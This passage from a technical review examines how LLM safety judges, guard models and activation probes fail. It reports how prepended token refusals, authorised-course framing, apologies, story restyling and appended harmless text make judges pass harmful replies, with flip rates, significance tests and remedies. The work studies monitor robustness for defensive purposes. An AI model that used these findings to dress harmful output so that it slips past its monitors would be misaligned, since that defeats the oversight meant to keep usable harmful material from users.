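At the other extreme, HarmBench would have caught all 6 of its original misses in story form and missed 18 other stories, giving p ≈ 0.02. The same calculation gives p-values of 0.002 to 0.15 for ShieldGemma and 0.06 to 0.13 for WildGuard, whose misses rose from 1 to 6. The evidence is good for HarmBench, weaker for ShieldGemma and only suggestive for WildGuard. These p-values don't account for the study testing three styles on four judges, which makes it more likely that at least one result arose by chance.

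Eiras and colleagues left out error bars because they ran the judges at temperature zero, where a model always picks its most probable next token. This removes most variation between runs, but a different set of 50 replies could still have given a different result. A tester would need about 350 harmful replies to measure a miss rate near 0.36 to within five percentage points either way.

The judges may also have seen similar replies in training. Some of the data came from HarmBench, and the researchers note that the other three judges were released after the dataset. This familiarity would make the judges look better on the original replies and could exaggerate the drop after restyling.

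### Choosing the safer of two replies

Chen and Goldfarb-Tarrant, at the AI company Cohere, used a much larger dataset. Safety specialists wrote 576 prompts about child sexual abuse material, sexual content, toxicity, misinformation and self-harm, and several chat models answered them. This gave 2,303 pairs of replies, half of them about child sexual abuse material. Each of 11 judges read the conversation and both replies, then chose the safer reply or a tie. The judges came from the GPT-4, Claude 3, Llama 3, Mistral and Command R families. All were available by mid-2024, so they are several generations behind current models.

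The researchers tested five features, which they call artifacts:

- An apology at the start, which also claims that the chatbot cannot respond.
- An appeal to authority, in the form of a made-up citation.
- Verbosity, meaning a longer rewording by Command R with the same meaning.
- A chatty closing line that offers help with something else.
- Position, meaning which of the two replies comes first in the judge's prompt.

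In the first test, tie detection, the judge compared a reply with an altered copy of itself. Since the change has no bearing on safety, the right answer is always a tie. The score is

net win rate = (choices of the altered copy − choices of the original) / all pairs.

A score of 100% means the judge always picked the altered copy, and −100% means it always picked the original. Zero can mean the judge always answered "tie" or that its wrong answers were split evenly between the two copies.

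The second test, win-rate shift, is closer to how researchers compare models. The judge first compared the unaltered replies of two chat models, which gave each model a win rate. The researchers then added the artifact to every reply from one model and measured how much its win rate changed. They repeated this for the other model and averaged the two changes. In both tests, they showed the judge each pair in both orders so that a preference for the first or second reply would not distort the results for the other artifacts.

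The table gives the lowest and highest scores among the 11 judges. Positive numbers favour the artifact or, for position, the first reply.

| Artifact | Tie detection, % | Win-rate shift, points |
|---|---|---|
| Apology | −49 to +97 | −8 to +15 |
| Citation | −48 to +2 | −8 to 0 |
| Verbosity | −25 to +8 | −2 to 0 |
| Closing offer | −17 to +10 | −1 to +2 |
| Position | −36 to +64 | −29 to +18 |

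In tie detection, nine judges strongly favoured the copy with the apology. GPT-4 Turbo did so almost every time, giving that copy a net win rate of 97% in the paper's detailed results and 98% in its summary. Command R favoured the copy without the apology, and Command R Plus nearly always rated the two copies as tied. In realistic pairs, the apology shifted win rates by at most 15 points, but by more than 2 points for nine of the 11 judges.

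Judges counted the made-up citation against a reply more often than in its favor. Chen and Goldfarb-Tarrant expected the opposite, because safe answers about misinformation often cite sources, and they don't explain the result. In a few cases, the judges may have had a fair reason. A false citation makes a conspiracy theory more persuasive and so arguably more harmful, which would mean the correct answer was no longer a tie. But this can't explain much of the effect, because few of the pairs concerned misinformation.

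Verbosity moved no judge's win rate by more than 2.5 points, and the closing offer had about as little effect. Position mattered most in realistic pairs, where Claude 3 Haiku, for example, favoured the second reply by 29 points. A monitor that reads one reply at a time can't have this bias, but the bias can distort a published comparison of two models unless the tester runs every pair in both orders.

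Random variation between runs was too small to explain the apology results. GPT-4 Turbo changed 5.7% of its votes when given identical input again, even at temperature zero, but these changes largely cancelled out. No judge's win rates moved by more than 0.6 points between runs.

### Why the apology matters less in realistic pairs

A simple model explains the gap between the two tests. Suppose a judge's score for how much safer reply A is than reply B is d, and an apology adds a bonus b to A. The judge picks A when

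d + b > 0.

In tie detection, the two replies have the same content, so d is zero. A judge that doesn't answer "tie" will pick the apologetic copy every time, even if b is tiny. With two different replies, the apology changes the choice only if A was behind by less than b. For example, if d is spread evenly from −5 to +5 and b is 0.5, the apology raises A's win rate from 50% to 55%, whereas the same judge would pick the apologetic copy 100% of the time in tie detection.

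Tie detection is therefore a sensitive way to find a bias but a poor measure of how much harm it does. For model comparisons, win-rate shift is a better measure. A shift of 15 points would give one of two equally safe models a 65% win rate, which is more than enough to change a ranking.

Neither number measures how often a monitor that reads single replies would pass a harmful one because of an apology. Measuring this requires adding the apology to individual replies and counting how many verdicts change. Harmful replies with apologies also occur without an attacker. *The Refusal--Compliance Tradeoff* (2026), an audit of over 7 million replies, lists "safety-prefaced compliance" among the behaviours that rule-based classifiers handle badly.

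### Why agreement with humans did not predict robustness

Researchers usually validate a judge by measuring how often it agrees with people. Chen and Goldfarb-Tarrant measured each judge's agreement with the human labels on the unaltered pairs, and ranking the judges by agreement gave a different order from ranking them by robustness.

| Judge | Agreement with humans | Apology, tie detection | Apology, win-rate shift |
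|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3 70B | 71% | +66 | +6 |
| Claude 3 Sonnet | 70% | +46 | +4 |
| GPT-4o Mini | 69% | +76 | +12 |
| GPT-4o | 68% | +83 | +13 |
| Mistral Large | 68% | +39 | +1 |
| GPT-4 Turbo | 67% | +97 | +15 |
| Claude 3 Haiku | 66% | +67 | +10 |
| Llama 3 8B | 66% | +48 | +12 |
| Mixtral 8x7B | 65% | +40 | +5 |
| Command R Plus | 62% | −2 | +1 |
| Command R | 62% | −49 | −8 |

Command R Plus was almost unaffected by the apology but tied for the lowest agreement with humans. Across the 11 judges, human agreement and the size of the apology effect in tie detection have a correlation of about +0.5, so the judges that agreed most with humans were, if anything, more biased. Without Command R Plus, the correlation falls to about +0.2. Eleven judges are too few to establish a trend, but these results are no reason to expect that a judge with high human agreement will ignore apologies.

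The likely cause is that apologies tend to appear in safe replies in ordinary data, so a judge can agree with people just by detecting apologies. The altered copies reveal this shortcut because they add apologies to safe and unsafe replies alike.

Human agreement is also an imperfect measure in this dataset because the annotators and the judges had different instructions about ties. The researchers let annotators answer "tie" when two replies were very similar, but encouraged them to pick the better-written reply when both were equally safe. They told the judges to answer "tie" whenever the replies were equally safe. A judge that followed its instructions would therefore disagree with the human label on some pairs, which may have lowered the score of any judge that often answered "tie".

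Swapping the order of the replies moved Command R Plus's win rates by 13 points, so its robustness scores did not come simply from answering "tie" to everything. *PRIMEAPE* (2026), a multilingual benchmark, found that later judges also have trouble with ties, answering "tie" too rarely even though most human labels on safety were ties. Only Gemini 2.5 Pro beat always guessing the most common label on overall accuracy.

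Using a larger model did not reliably help. Larger models usually agreed with people more than smaller ones from the same family did, and in four of the five families the apology effect in realistic pairs was stronger for the smaller model. But GPT-4 Turbo had the strongest apology effect of all.

### Juries of several models

If judges have different biases, a vote among them might cancel some of their errors. Chen and Goldfarb-Tarrant tested three juries, each deciding by majority vote. One contained the larger model from each family and another the smaller ones. They hand-picked the third, called Strong, choosing Command R Plus for its robustness, and Claude 3 Sonnet and Llama 3 70B for their high agreement with humans and their opposite position biases.

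All three juries agreed with people about as well as the best single judge, at 70% or 71%. The jury of small models did better than any of its members. The Strong jury was the most robust of the three and much less sensitive than individual judges, but apologies and position still affected its verdicts.

The members' individual scores suggest why. A majority vote can remove a bias that one member has, but it keeps a bias that most members share. In tie detection, Llama 3 70B and Claude 3 Sonnet favoured the apology by 66% and 46%. If each answered "tie" whenever it did not pick the apologetic copy, both picked that copy on between 12% and 46% of pairs, and on those pairs they would outvote Command R Plus. Two of the three members also leaned toward the first reply in realistic pairs.

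The researchers also chose the Strong jury after seeing how its members did on these artifacts, then tested it on the same artifacts and data. Some of its advantage may come from that choice. A fairer test would use one set of artifacts to choose the members and another to test the jury.

Later work has found that shared errors limit juries in general. *SLMJury* (2026), a study of judges that check whether answers are correct, gives the variance of a jury's average error as

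(1/K) · ε(1 − ε) · [1 + (K − 1)ρ],

where K is the number of judges, ε is each judge's error rate and ρ is the average correlation between two judges' errors. With independent errors, ρ is zero and the variance shrinks in proportion to K. With identical errors, ρ is one and adding judges has no effect. The best three-judge jury in that study was only 0.06 percentage points more accurate than the best single judge. *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes* (2026) found that the best single judge did better than the whole panel.

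Under the formula, a jury of K judges with an average error correlation of ρ carries as much information as K / [1 + (K − 1)ρ] independent judges. Hossain, Yousefi and Lim (2026), in *Agreement Overstates Evidence*, measured an average error correlation of 0.21 among ten judges, so the ten were worth about 3.5 independent ones. Errors were more strongly correlated among the most accurate judges, including those from different companies. Hossain and colleagues recommend using a small set of trusted labels to find shared mistakes before choosing how to combine the votes. Here, that set should include replies with misleading apologies and unusual styles, since ordinary replies would not reveal a shared preference for them.

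A jury can still help find doubtful cases. *Jagged Judges* (2026), a study from Meta, asked nine models to judge the same items and then pushed back on each verdict. The size of the initial majority was a better predictor of which verdicts would change than repeated runs of one judge. A developer could send split decisions to a human reviewer, though this would miss errors that all the judges share.

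### Two kinds of added length

Length had almost no effect in Chen and Goldfarb-Tarrant's realistic pairs, but it had a very large effect in another experiment by Eiras and colleagues. They kept harmful replies intact and appended harmless text of varying length. HarmBench's false negative rate rose from 0.12 with nothing added to 0.94 with the longest addition.

The two experiments differ in that rewording a reply at greater length keeps the whole text about the harmful task, while appending harmless text lowers the harmful share. For example, a 300-word harmful reply might be reworded into 600 words, all on the harmful task. If 1,700 harmless words were added to the original instead, only 15% of the text would be harmful. A judge that reacts to the overall impression of a reply would treat the original and the reworded version alike, but could rate the padded version as safe. Activation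 probes that average over a long text have a related weakness.

The judging task also differed. In a comparison, the judge only has to say which reply is safer, and in tie detection it also has the shorter original next to the longer copy. HarmBench had to judge each reply on its own. It is also a smaller and older model than most of the judges in the other study.

The rise in HarmBench's misses may not be due to length alone, because the appended text was not neutral in content. A cleaner test would vary the amount of text and its wording separately. The researchers also tried other harmless additions, which completely changed the judges' ranking. WildGuard, the most accurate judge on the original replies, missed every harmful reply with two of these additions, while HarmBench was the least affected overall. Yet HarmBench had lost the most from storytelling, so good results against one kind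 of change don't necessarily carry over to another.

*When the Judge Changes, So Does the Measurement* (2026) gives some evidence, from a task other than safety, that stronger judges are less biased toward padded answers but still show some bias. It added fixed, innocuous text to answers in LLMBar, a benchmark for judging how well a model followed instructions. The score for bias toward the padded answer was 0.547 for a small Qwen3 model and about 0.13 for the much stronger MiniMax.

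Appended text is more worrying for a monitor because the user can ignore it. Chen and Goldfarb-Tarrant suggest asking judges narrower questions, such as whether a reply contains misinformation, instead of which reply is safer. Adding harmless text around the harmful part doesn't change the correct answer to such a question. They did not test whether judges answer these narrower questions correctly.

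### Evidence from newer judges

Nobody seems to have repeated either experiment exactly on 2026 models, but several studies have tested newer judges in related ways. Jagged Judges tested GPT-5.4, Claude Opus 4.6 and Gemini 3.1 Pro, among others, and about half of its tasks concerned safety or toxicity. Repeating the question, adding a random string to the prompt or swapping the order of two arguments changed between 2% and 9% of verdicts, depending on the judge. The researchers deliberately chose borderline items, so the rate on ordinary replies may be lower. They avoided paraphrases because these can subtly change the meaning, a risk that Eiras and colleagues addressed with new human labels.

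In *Safety is Contextual, LLM-Judges Are Not*, Alloula, Licini and colleagues (2026), again including Goldfarb-Tarrant, tested 13 judges, among them GPT-5.2 and Claude 4.5 Sonnet. The judges mostly read user prompts, and adding an irrelevant explanation to the text caused no notable drop in performance. This is encouraging, though an overall score can stay level while individual verdicts change in both directions. An explanation of unrelated slang is also a much weaker cue than an apology, which is actually associated with safe replies.

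Newer judges are also sensitive to the wording of their instructions. In *Are LLM Safety Judges Policy-Invariant?* (2026), rewriting the safety policy changed verdicts significantly more often than rerunning the same prompt did, for all four models tested. *Reliable to Expressive* reports one remedy, which is to train the judge on many versions of the grading criteria. The accuracy of its 12-billion-parameter judge stayed between 94.1% and 94.9% under three contrasting sets of instructions. Training could instead vary the style of the replies.

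The judges tested in *A Coin Flip for Safety* (2026) include two that Eiras and colleagues also tested, HarmBench and Llama Guard 3. The study collected 6,642 human labels for replies from several models under several jailbreak attacks. On average, the judges did only slightly better than chance, although they had agreed closely with people in earlier validation. This result understates their accuracy in ordinary use, because people labelled only replies that another automatic judge had already called harmful, which excluded most of the obvious refusals that any judge would get right. But the comparison between attacks and models does show that a judge's accuracy on one model's replies may not hold for another's.

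The weaknesses also differ from judge to judge. *Who Judges the Judges?* (2026), a Chinese benchmark with seven judges, found that some based their verdicts on the apparent format of the task rather than the content of the reply. A single overall score hid these differences. Zhou and colleagues came closest to repeating the apology test on recent guard models, and found that most judges barely reacted to added sentences, while a few had specific weaknesses.

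## Fixed sentences added to unchanged replies

In September 2026, Zhou and colleagues published a test that added a fixed piece of text before or after a reply, leaving the reply byte-for-byte unchanged. A judge then gave a verdict on each version separately.

Adding fixed sentences to an unchanged reply lets a program confirm that all the harmful text is still there, whereas a restyled reply may have lost some practical detail. But this method can't test what happens when a list becomes prose or when the tone changes throughout.

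### The replies, additions and judges

The 600 replies, half harmful and half refusals, came from JailbreakBench, a benchmark Eiras and colleagues also used. They were written by GPT-3.5 Turbo, GPT-4, Llama 2 7B and Vicuna 13B, which are all at least two generations old. About 60% of the replies stop mid-sentence because of a length limit. The cut is the same in both versions of a reply, so it doesn't favour either one, but the results may not carry over to current models' longer, complete answers.

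The harm labels came from a classifier, not people. *JailbreakBench* (2024) compared six candidate judges' labels with those of three experts before choosing Llama 3 70B.

Zhou and colleagues wrote nine additions. Six went onto harmful replies to make them sound safer:

- Four changed only the tone: a disclaimer, a passage of ethical reflection, a mock block of safety reasoning and a moralising ending.
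- Two added a claim. One presented the reply as material for an authorised security course. The other was a token refusal that led into the answer as a hypothetical.

The other three were added to refusals to make them sound dangerous: a closing lecture about the harm such requests can cause, a preface that named dangerous topics, and a preface that announced compliance.

The simplest of the eight judges searched for refusal phrases. GPT-4o-mini, DeepSeek-Chat, Qwen-Plus and Claude Haiku 4.5 each graded every reply with the same rubric. A separate judge used GPT-4o-mini with a shorter rubric in the style of StrongREJECT, an earlier tool for grading jailbreaks. The last two judges were the guard models Llama Guard 4 and gpt-oss-safeguard-20b. None of the general models was its vendor's strongest, which the researchers attributed to cost and rate limits.

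### From a flip rate to a significance test

The flip rate counts only replies that the judge got right the first time:

flip rate = correct verdicts that change after the addition / correct verdicts before it.

Without this condition, a judge that already missed many harmful replies would have fewer verdicts left to lose and could look robust for that reason. GPT-4o-mini correctly called 291 of the 300 harmful replies unsafe. After the token refusal, 58 of the 291 became "safe", a flip rate of 19.9%. Two replies moved the other way. The four possible outcomes were:

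| | Unsafe with the refusal added | Safe with the refusal added |
|---|---|---|
| Unsafe in original form | 233 | 58 |
| Safe in original form | 2 | 7 |

The false negative rate rose from 9 in 300 to 65 in 300, or from 3% to about 22%.

McNemar's test is the same paired test as in the calculation for HarmBench's missed stories, so only the 60 changed verdicts count. If either direction were equally likely, the probability of a split at least as uneven as 58 to 2 would be

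p = 2 × (1 + 60 + 1,770) / 2⁶⁰ ≈ 3 × 10⁻¹⁵.

The three numbers in brackets are the numbers of ways that none, one or two of the 60 changes could go to the rarer side. The factor of 2 is there because either side could be the rarer one.

Each judge was tested on nine additions, so one result may look significant by chance. The Holm correction accounts for this by multiplying the smallest of the nine p-values by nine, the next smallest by eight, and so on. For example, the moralising ending changed seven of GPT-4o-mini's verdicts, all to "unsafe". The raw p-value of 0.016 is below the usual threshold of 0.05, but it is the second smallest for that judge, and the correction raises it to 0.125.

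A bootstrap estimates how precise a flip rate is. The researcher draws 291 replies at random, with replacement, from the original 291, recomputes the flip rate, and repeats this thousands of times. The middle 95% of the results form a 95% confidence interval, which runs from about 15% to 25% for 58 flips. The real uncertainty is probably somewhat larger, because the four models answered many of the same requests and their replies are not fully independent.

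### The noise floor

Zhou and colleagues set every judge reached through an API to temperature zero, but verdicts still sometimes changed when a judge saw the same text again. GPT-4o-mini's verdict changed in 0.5% of repeated judgements, far below its 19.9% flip rate. DeepSeek's changed in 4.8%, which is more than its highest flip rate with any addition, 3.5%.

At a change rate of 4.8%, judging the 300 harmful replies again should change about 14 of DeepSeek's verdicts. The course framing changed 12 and the token refusal 13, so the totals look like noise. But noise should on average push as many verdicts one way as the other, and ten of the 12 changes under the course framing went from "unsafe" to "safe". The raw p-value for that split is 0.039, but the corrected one is 0.35. The additions may have a small effect on DeepSeek that this experiment can't distinguish from chance. Judging every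 reply several times with and without the additions would give a better answer.

The subtraction can be made explicit. *Are LLM Safety Judges Policy-Invariant?* runs the same prompt three times and counts how many of the three possible pairs of verdicts disagree, then defines

excess flip rate = flip rate after a change − disagreement rate on identical input.

By this measure, the token refusal has an excess of 19.4 points on GPT-4o-mini, and DeepSeek's worst result is −1.3 points. Subtracting the noise floor matters for newer judges too. In that study, rewording the safety policy changed 7% to 9% of GPT-5.4-mini's verdicts. This looked like the worst result of the four small judges until the researchers subtracted a noise floor of 6.8%. GPT-5.6 Sol, a much larger model, had a floor of 6.3%.

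*Pinned and Still Unstable* (Ayyagari, 2026) measured this noise in comparisons of general answers rather than in safety verdicts. Four judges each judged the same items ten times at temperature zero. Claude Haiku 4.5 changed 0.13% of its verdicts on one benchmark and Claude Sonnet 4.5 changed between 5% and 10%, a roughly 40-fold range across judges from the same cloud platform. Gemini 2.5 Pro's noise was concentrated on close calls. On items where its verdict ever changed, it changed about 40% of the time.

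The cause is probably the way companies serve these models. Computers round after each addition, so the order of a long sum affects the last digits, and that order can depend on which other requests the server is handling. In models that send each token to a few specialised subnetworks, other users' requests can also affect which subnetworks a token goes to. Ayyagari treats these as likely explanations but did not isolate their effects.

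A noise floor measured on one task can't be used for another. *The Coin Flip Judge?* (2026) reports a flip rate of 2.8% for GPT-4o-mini at temperature zero, several times the figure from the safety replies. In the study of added sentences, the noise estimate for Llama Guard 4 is the weakest, because Zhou and colleagues did not repeat the judgements of the original replies and had to infer it from repeated judgements of replies with additions.

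### Which additions changed which verdicts

Most judges barely moved, and the large effects came from particular pairings of a judge and an addition. These are some of the results on the 300 harmful replies:

| Judge | Addition | Unsafe to safe | Safe to unsafe | Flip rate | Corrected p |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o-mini | Token refusal | 58 | 2 | 19.9% | < 0.0001 |
| GPT-4o-mini | Ethical reflection | 14 | 5 | 4.8% | 0.45 |
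| Llama Guard 4 | Course framing | 34 | 1 | 12.3% | < 0.0001 |
| Llama Guard 4 | Token refusal | 23 | 0 | 8.3% | < 0.0001 |
| Llama Guard 4 | Ethical reflection | 10 | 1 | 3.6% | 0.07 |
| Llama Guard 4 | Moralising ending | 0 | 16 | 0% | < 0.001 |
| DeepSeek | Course framing | 10 | 2 | 3.5% | 0.35 |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | Disclaimer | 0 | 10 | 0% | 0.02 |

Claude changed only 0.4% of its correct verdicts under the token refusal, and gpt-oss-safeguard-20b changed no more than 1.2% under any addition. That guard could write up to 4,000 tokens, including its reasoning, while the other language models had 16 or 20 tokens for a bare verdict. Reasoning first may explain its robustness, but nobody tested it with reasoning turned off. Llama Guard 4 is also trained for moderation but was less robust, so that training alone doesn't protect a judge.

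A guard with a flip rate of zero can still react strongly to an added sentence. The moralising ending made Llama Guard 4 flag 16 of the 23 harmful replies that it had missed. These changes don't count as flips, because the first verdict was wrong, and they improve the guard's accuracy. But the same reaction could cause false alarms on harmless replies that end with a stern remark. The only harmless replies that Zhou and colleagues tested were refusals, not ordinary answers.

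The keyword judge relied so heavily on a shortcut that adding a single preface announcing compliance made it label as "unsafe" all 287 refusals it had previously classed as safe.

### Whether an added claim is still style

The tone-only additions had a small effect. As a group, they changed 2.1% of GPT-4o-mini's correct verdicts and 1.7% of Llama Guard 4's, the two vulnerable judges. Both rates are several times the noise floor. Of these additions, the passage of ethical reflection had the largest effect, but even that was not statistically significant after correction for multiple tests, so Zhou and colleagues call the tone results suggestive.

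The large effects all came from additions that make a claim, so one could object, with some justification, that the study measured something other than style. Zhou and colleagues concede this for the token refusal, and a statement that the material belongs to an authorised course would matter to a human reviewer if it were true. Both additions also combine more than one element. The researchers can't say whether the refusal or the hypothetical framing misled GPT-4o-mini, and the course framing is a familiar jailbreak device moved from the user's prompt into the reply.

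Gao (2026), in *How Reliable Is Your Jailbreak Judge?*, ran a similar test that separates some of these parts. Gao kept the harmful text of human-labelled HarmBench replies verbatim and tried four additions on three small general models and HarmBench's trained classifier. One addition was a plain refusal with no hypothetical framing, and another was a friendly greeting and farewell that made no claim about the reply. The table gives the share of correct "harmful" verdicts that changed.

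| Judge | Correct verdicts at the start | Plain refusal | Greeting and farewell | Any of the four |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| HarmBench classifier | about 263 | 0.4% | 0.4% | 3.4% |
| Phi-3.5-mini | 175 | 39% | 18% | 57% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 47 | 83% | 47% | 83% |
| Qwen2.5-3B | 16 | 88% | 69% | 100% |

A refusal can therefore mislead a judge without any hypothetical framing, and even small talk can mislead weak judges. These rates probably exaggerate the danger for better judges. The two Qwen models caught only 17% and 6% of the harmful replies before anything was added, so they already leaned strongly toward "not harmful" and a slight push may have been enough to change their verdicts. Gao did not tune the prompts, and all the judges ran in a compressed 4-bit form. The HarmBench classifier was tested on data that its developers had built to validate it. Its robustness here also applies only to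 short additions, since it did badly when Eiras and colleagues appended long harmless text.

The last column counts a reply if any of the four additions changed its verdict, which is the relevant figure for an attacker who can try all four. Zhou and colleagues' main flip rates are for one addition at a time, so an attacker who could choose among the six additions made for harmful replies could achieve a higher flip rate than 19.9% or 12.3%.

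The results by harm category give the objection some further support. The token refusal changed 46% of GPT-4o-mini's correct verdicts on disinformation and 44% on sexual content, but only 6% on economic harm and none of 17 on malware. A preface that withdraws an assertion could make disinformation less harmful, as in the chemtrails example, but working malicious code does the same damage under any preface. But the 29% rate for physical harm doesn't fit this pattern well, and some categories contain few replies.

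"Style" is therefore a poor name for the token refusal and the course framing. The changed verdicts are still errors for a monitor that should keep usable harmful material from a user. A preface written by the monitored model is not evidence that a course exists or that anyone authorised it. Other judges also gave the right verdict on the same texts, so the cases were still decidable with the additions.

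### What the human checks add

Two annotators reviewed 100 flips and 45 controls for Zhou and colleagues. They agreed with the judge's original verdict in 90 of the flips. In the other ten, the benchmark had mislabelled responses as refusals when they contained usable harmful content, often as roleplay. The annotators therefore agreed with the original verdict in all 44 sampled flips from "unsafe" to "safe", which are the dangerous ones. Across all 145 items, the human and benchmark labels disagreed 8% of the time.

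The check is weaker than the totals suggest. About half of the sampled flips came from the keyword judge, whose flips hardly needed checking. One annotator was an author of the paper. The other was a student in the same lab who did not know the hypothesis and labelled only 40 items. The paper also reports perfect agreement that the additions left the content intact, but the method guarantees this by leaving the original replies unchanged.

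Gao had two people independently label 80 replies whose verdicts had changed. They disagreed on five, and a review found that all 80 replies still contained the harmful content. In two of the five cases, the opening refusal had misled the annotator. Human labels used to validate a monitor may therefore contain the same error as the monitor's verdicts, so developers should tell annotators to read past an opening refusal.

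### A shorter rubric

The most effective remedy in the study was a shorter rubric. With the same model and replies, the token refusal changed 5 of GPT-4o-mini's verdicts instead of 58, and the flip rate fell from 19.9% to 1.7%. Unlike naming the intended feature during fine-tuning, shortening the rubric requires no training.

The longer rubric already warned the judge to grade content, not tone, and stated that a reply which begins by refusing and then supplies the details is unsafe. It also defined refusal at some length and listed several kinds of reply to count as safe, including ones that only refuse or moralise. The shorter rubric told the judge to ignore framing and check only whether specific, convincing and actionable harmful content was present. One plausible explanation is that the longer text drew attention to refusals and gave GPT-4o-mini a category for these replies. But the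 rubrics differ in several ways, and the experiment doesn't show which difference mattered. Claude and gpt-oss-safeguard-20b also used the longer rubric, without the same problem.

This kind of robustness could bring more false alarms. The published counts imply that GPT-4o-mini with the shorter rubric classed only about 260 of the 300 refusals as safe. Some of the remaining 40 or so are probably the mislabelled roleplay replies, but it is still worth measuring a shorter rubric's false positive rate alongside its flip rate.

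A rubric that works on one model may not work on another. *Are LLM Safety Judges Policy-Invariant?* found that moving a policy's exceptions to the front, without changing its meaning, altered 9.1% of DeepSeek-V3.2's verdicts beyond its noise floor. Adding version numbers and committee notes to the policy altered between 2.5% and 10.5% of verdicts, depending on the judge, so irrelevant features of a rubric can also affect verdicts. GPT-5.4-mini was the steadiest of the four small judges under one base policy and the least steady under another. Equivalent rewordings changed none of GPT-5.6 Sol's verdicts beyond the noise floor, so stronger judges may be less sensitive to such rewording.

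Judges do respond to what a policy means. In the same study, switching from a strict policy to a lenient one changed 32% to 71% of verdicts, almost all from "unsafe" to "safe". But *Judging LLM-as-a-Judge* (2026) found much weaker control in a harsher test on health conversations. It reversed the meaning of each grading criterion, which should have reversed every verdict. Verdicts reversed in only 16.8% of the pairs with Gemma and 32.2% of those with Llama. A language model wrote the reversed criteria, and some may have been faulty despite a manual check, but this is unlikely to explain so large a shortfall. A clear instruction to ignore tone may have no effect on such a judge.

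### Why repeating the judgement barely helps

Zhou and colleagues also had GPT-4o-mini judge each reply three times and took the majority verdict. The flip rate under the token refusal fell only from 19.9% to 18.2%.

If a judge wrongly passes a particular reply with probability q each time, independently, the majority of three verdicts is wrong with probability

3q²(1 − q) + q³.

This is 0.7% for q = 0.05 and 99.3% for q = 0.95, so voting nearly eliminates occasional errors but makes consistent ones slightly more certain. If each of the 291 replies had flipped with a probability of about 20%, the majority vote would have cut the rate to roughly 10%. The actual drop was much smaller, which means that the refusal misled GPT-4o-mini nearly every time on some replies and rarely on others.

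*LLM Judges as Raters* (2026) found the same limit in essay scoring. Its judges gave very consistent scores, but each was too harsh or too lenient in its own way, and this bias hardly changed with temperature. Averaging more scores from one judge made the estimate more precise but did not remove the bias.

### Rankings of the monitored models

The token refusal misled GPT-4o-mini more often on some models' replies than on others, so its errors would not cancel out in a comparison of those models. The refusal changed 39% of the judge's correct verdicts on Vicuna's replies and 26% on Llama 2's, but 8% on those from GPT-3.5 and GPT-4. GPT-4o-mini called 93% of Vicuna's harmful replies and 99% of GPT-4's unsafe in their original form. If every reply began with this refusal, those shares would fall to about 57% and 91%.

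The rankings were unreliable even without added sentences. Any of the four models could come out safest, depending on the judge. GPT-4o-mini ranked Vicuna safest with the longer rubric and least safe with the shorter one. Claude and GPT-4o-mini agreed on 94.2% of verdicts but ranked different models safest.

This is because the differences between models were tiny. With the longer rubric, GPT-4o-mini called 70 of Vicuna's 75 harmful replies unsafe and 72 of Llama 2's, so Vicuna ranked safest by only two replies. Zhou and colleagues resampled the replies 2,000 times. For six of the seven judges built on language models, the model ranked safest kept first place in only 39% to 85% of the samples. For the seventh, gpt-oss-safeguard-20b, it did so in 98%. The researchers therefore don't claim that their additions reversed any ranking. The benchmark had also already labelled all these replies harmful,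 so a model could look safer only when a judge disagreed with the label.

Repeating the verdicts wouldn't settle such a ranking either. In Ayyagari's ten reruns with Gemini 2.5 Pro, the top three and top five always contained the same models, but between four and six of the nine gaps between neighbouring models were too small to be statistically meaningful. Most of that uncertainty came from the limited number of prompts, and only adding more prompts can reduce that part.

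## Probes that learn the phrasing of harmful datasets

Added sentences can mislead judges that read text. Wording may also mislead activation probes, even though a model's activations could represent what a request means however the user words it. In *False Sense of Security*, Wang, Wei and colleagues (2025) tested probes that read users' prompts, not replies. The probes were nearly perfect on familiar data but missed most harmful prompts from new datasets. The researchers concluded that the probes had mainly learned how the harmful training prompts were phrased, and they kept that conclusion in a version published at a 2026 conference.

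### One harmful and one harmless dataset

The researchers ran each prompt through a language model and recorded the final-layer activations at the last token. They then trained a support vector machine, a standard two-category classifier, on these activations. They used seven models from the Gemma 3, Llama 3.1 and Qwen2.5 families, with 4 to 72 billion parameters.

Each training set combined up to 500 harmful prompts from one dataset with up to 500 harmless prompts from another. For the test on new data, the probes were trained on harmless prompts from Alpaca, a collection of general instructions, and harmful prompts from either BeaverTailsEval or ForbiddenQuestions. They then classified harmless instructions from Dolly and harmful requests from HarmBench and AdvBench.

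| Test data | Accuracy | Drop, in points |
|---|---|---|
| Held-out prompts from the training datasets | 98.8–100% | |
| Dolly (harmless) | 79.2–95.2% | 4.2–20.8 |
| HarmBench (harmful) | 0–30.5% | 69.1–99.4 |
| AdvBench (harmful) | 0.4–43.4% | 56.2–99.0 |

The paper's text gives the range of drops as 15 to 99 points, but the smallest in its own table is 4.2.

Each new dataset has only one label, so accuracy on HarmBench is the share of harmful prompts that the probe flagged. In nine of the 14 combinations of model and training set, the probe flagged a larger share of Dolly's harmless prompts than of HarmBench's harmful ones. Flagging prompts at random would have worked better in those cases, which suggests that a badly placed threshold was not the only problem.

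Sentence form is a likely explanation. ForbiddenQuestions consists of questions, while Alpaca consists mostly of instructions, so a probe could do well in training by flagging questions. Such a probe would miss most requests in HarmBench and AdvBench, which are mostly phrased as commands. Wang and colleagues did not directly test whether the probes flag questions, but this would account for the especially low detection rates after training on ForbiddenQuestions, which were at most 7.5% on HarmBench.

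Changing which layer the probe read made little difference. In three models, probes on the first, middle and last layers caught between 23% and 46% of AdvBench. Probes on base models, which have had no safety training, did about as well as probes on the finished versions.

### Word counts, replaced content and paraphrases

The first of three controls was a naive Bayes classifier, which scores a prompt by how often its words and short phrases occur in each training category. It did not use activations. On held-out prompts from the training datasets, its accuracy was between 84% and 100%, and usually above 95%.

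This result shows that a high score on familiar data is no evidence that a probe has learned to recognize harm, since counting words is almost enough to get one. It doesn't show that the probes rely on the same words. Not every useful word is a nuisance feature, either, because a prompt that mentions a bomb is more likely to be harmful than one that doesn't.

For the second control, GPT-4o made each harmful prompt harmless while keeping its grammar and length. For example, "How to make a bomb" became "How to make a bread". The researchers trained probes on the original prompts, with Alpaca or Dolly as the harmless dataset, and tested them on the altered prompts. The probes correctly classified 8% to 37% of the altered prompts as harmless and flagged the rest as harmful.

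A probe that understood harm should classify nearly all of the altered prompts correctly as harmless. The paper is confusing on this point because one passage implies that such a probe would do worse on them. The later paraphrasing experiment makes sense only if the probe would classify them correctly.

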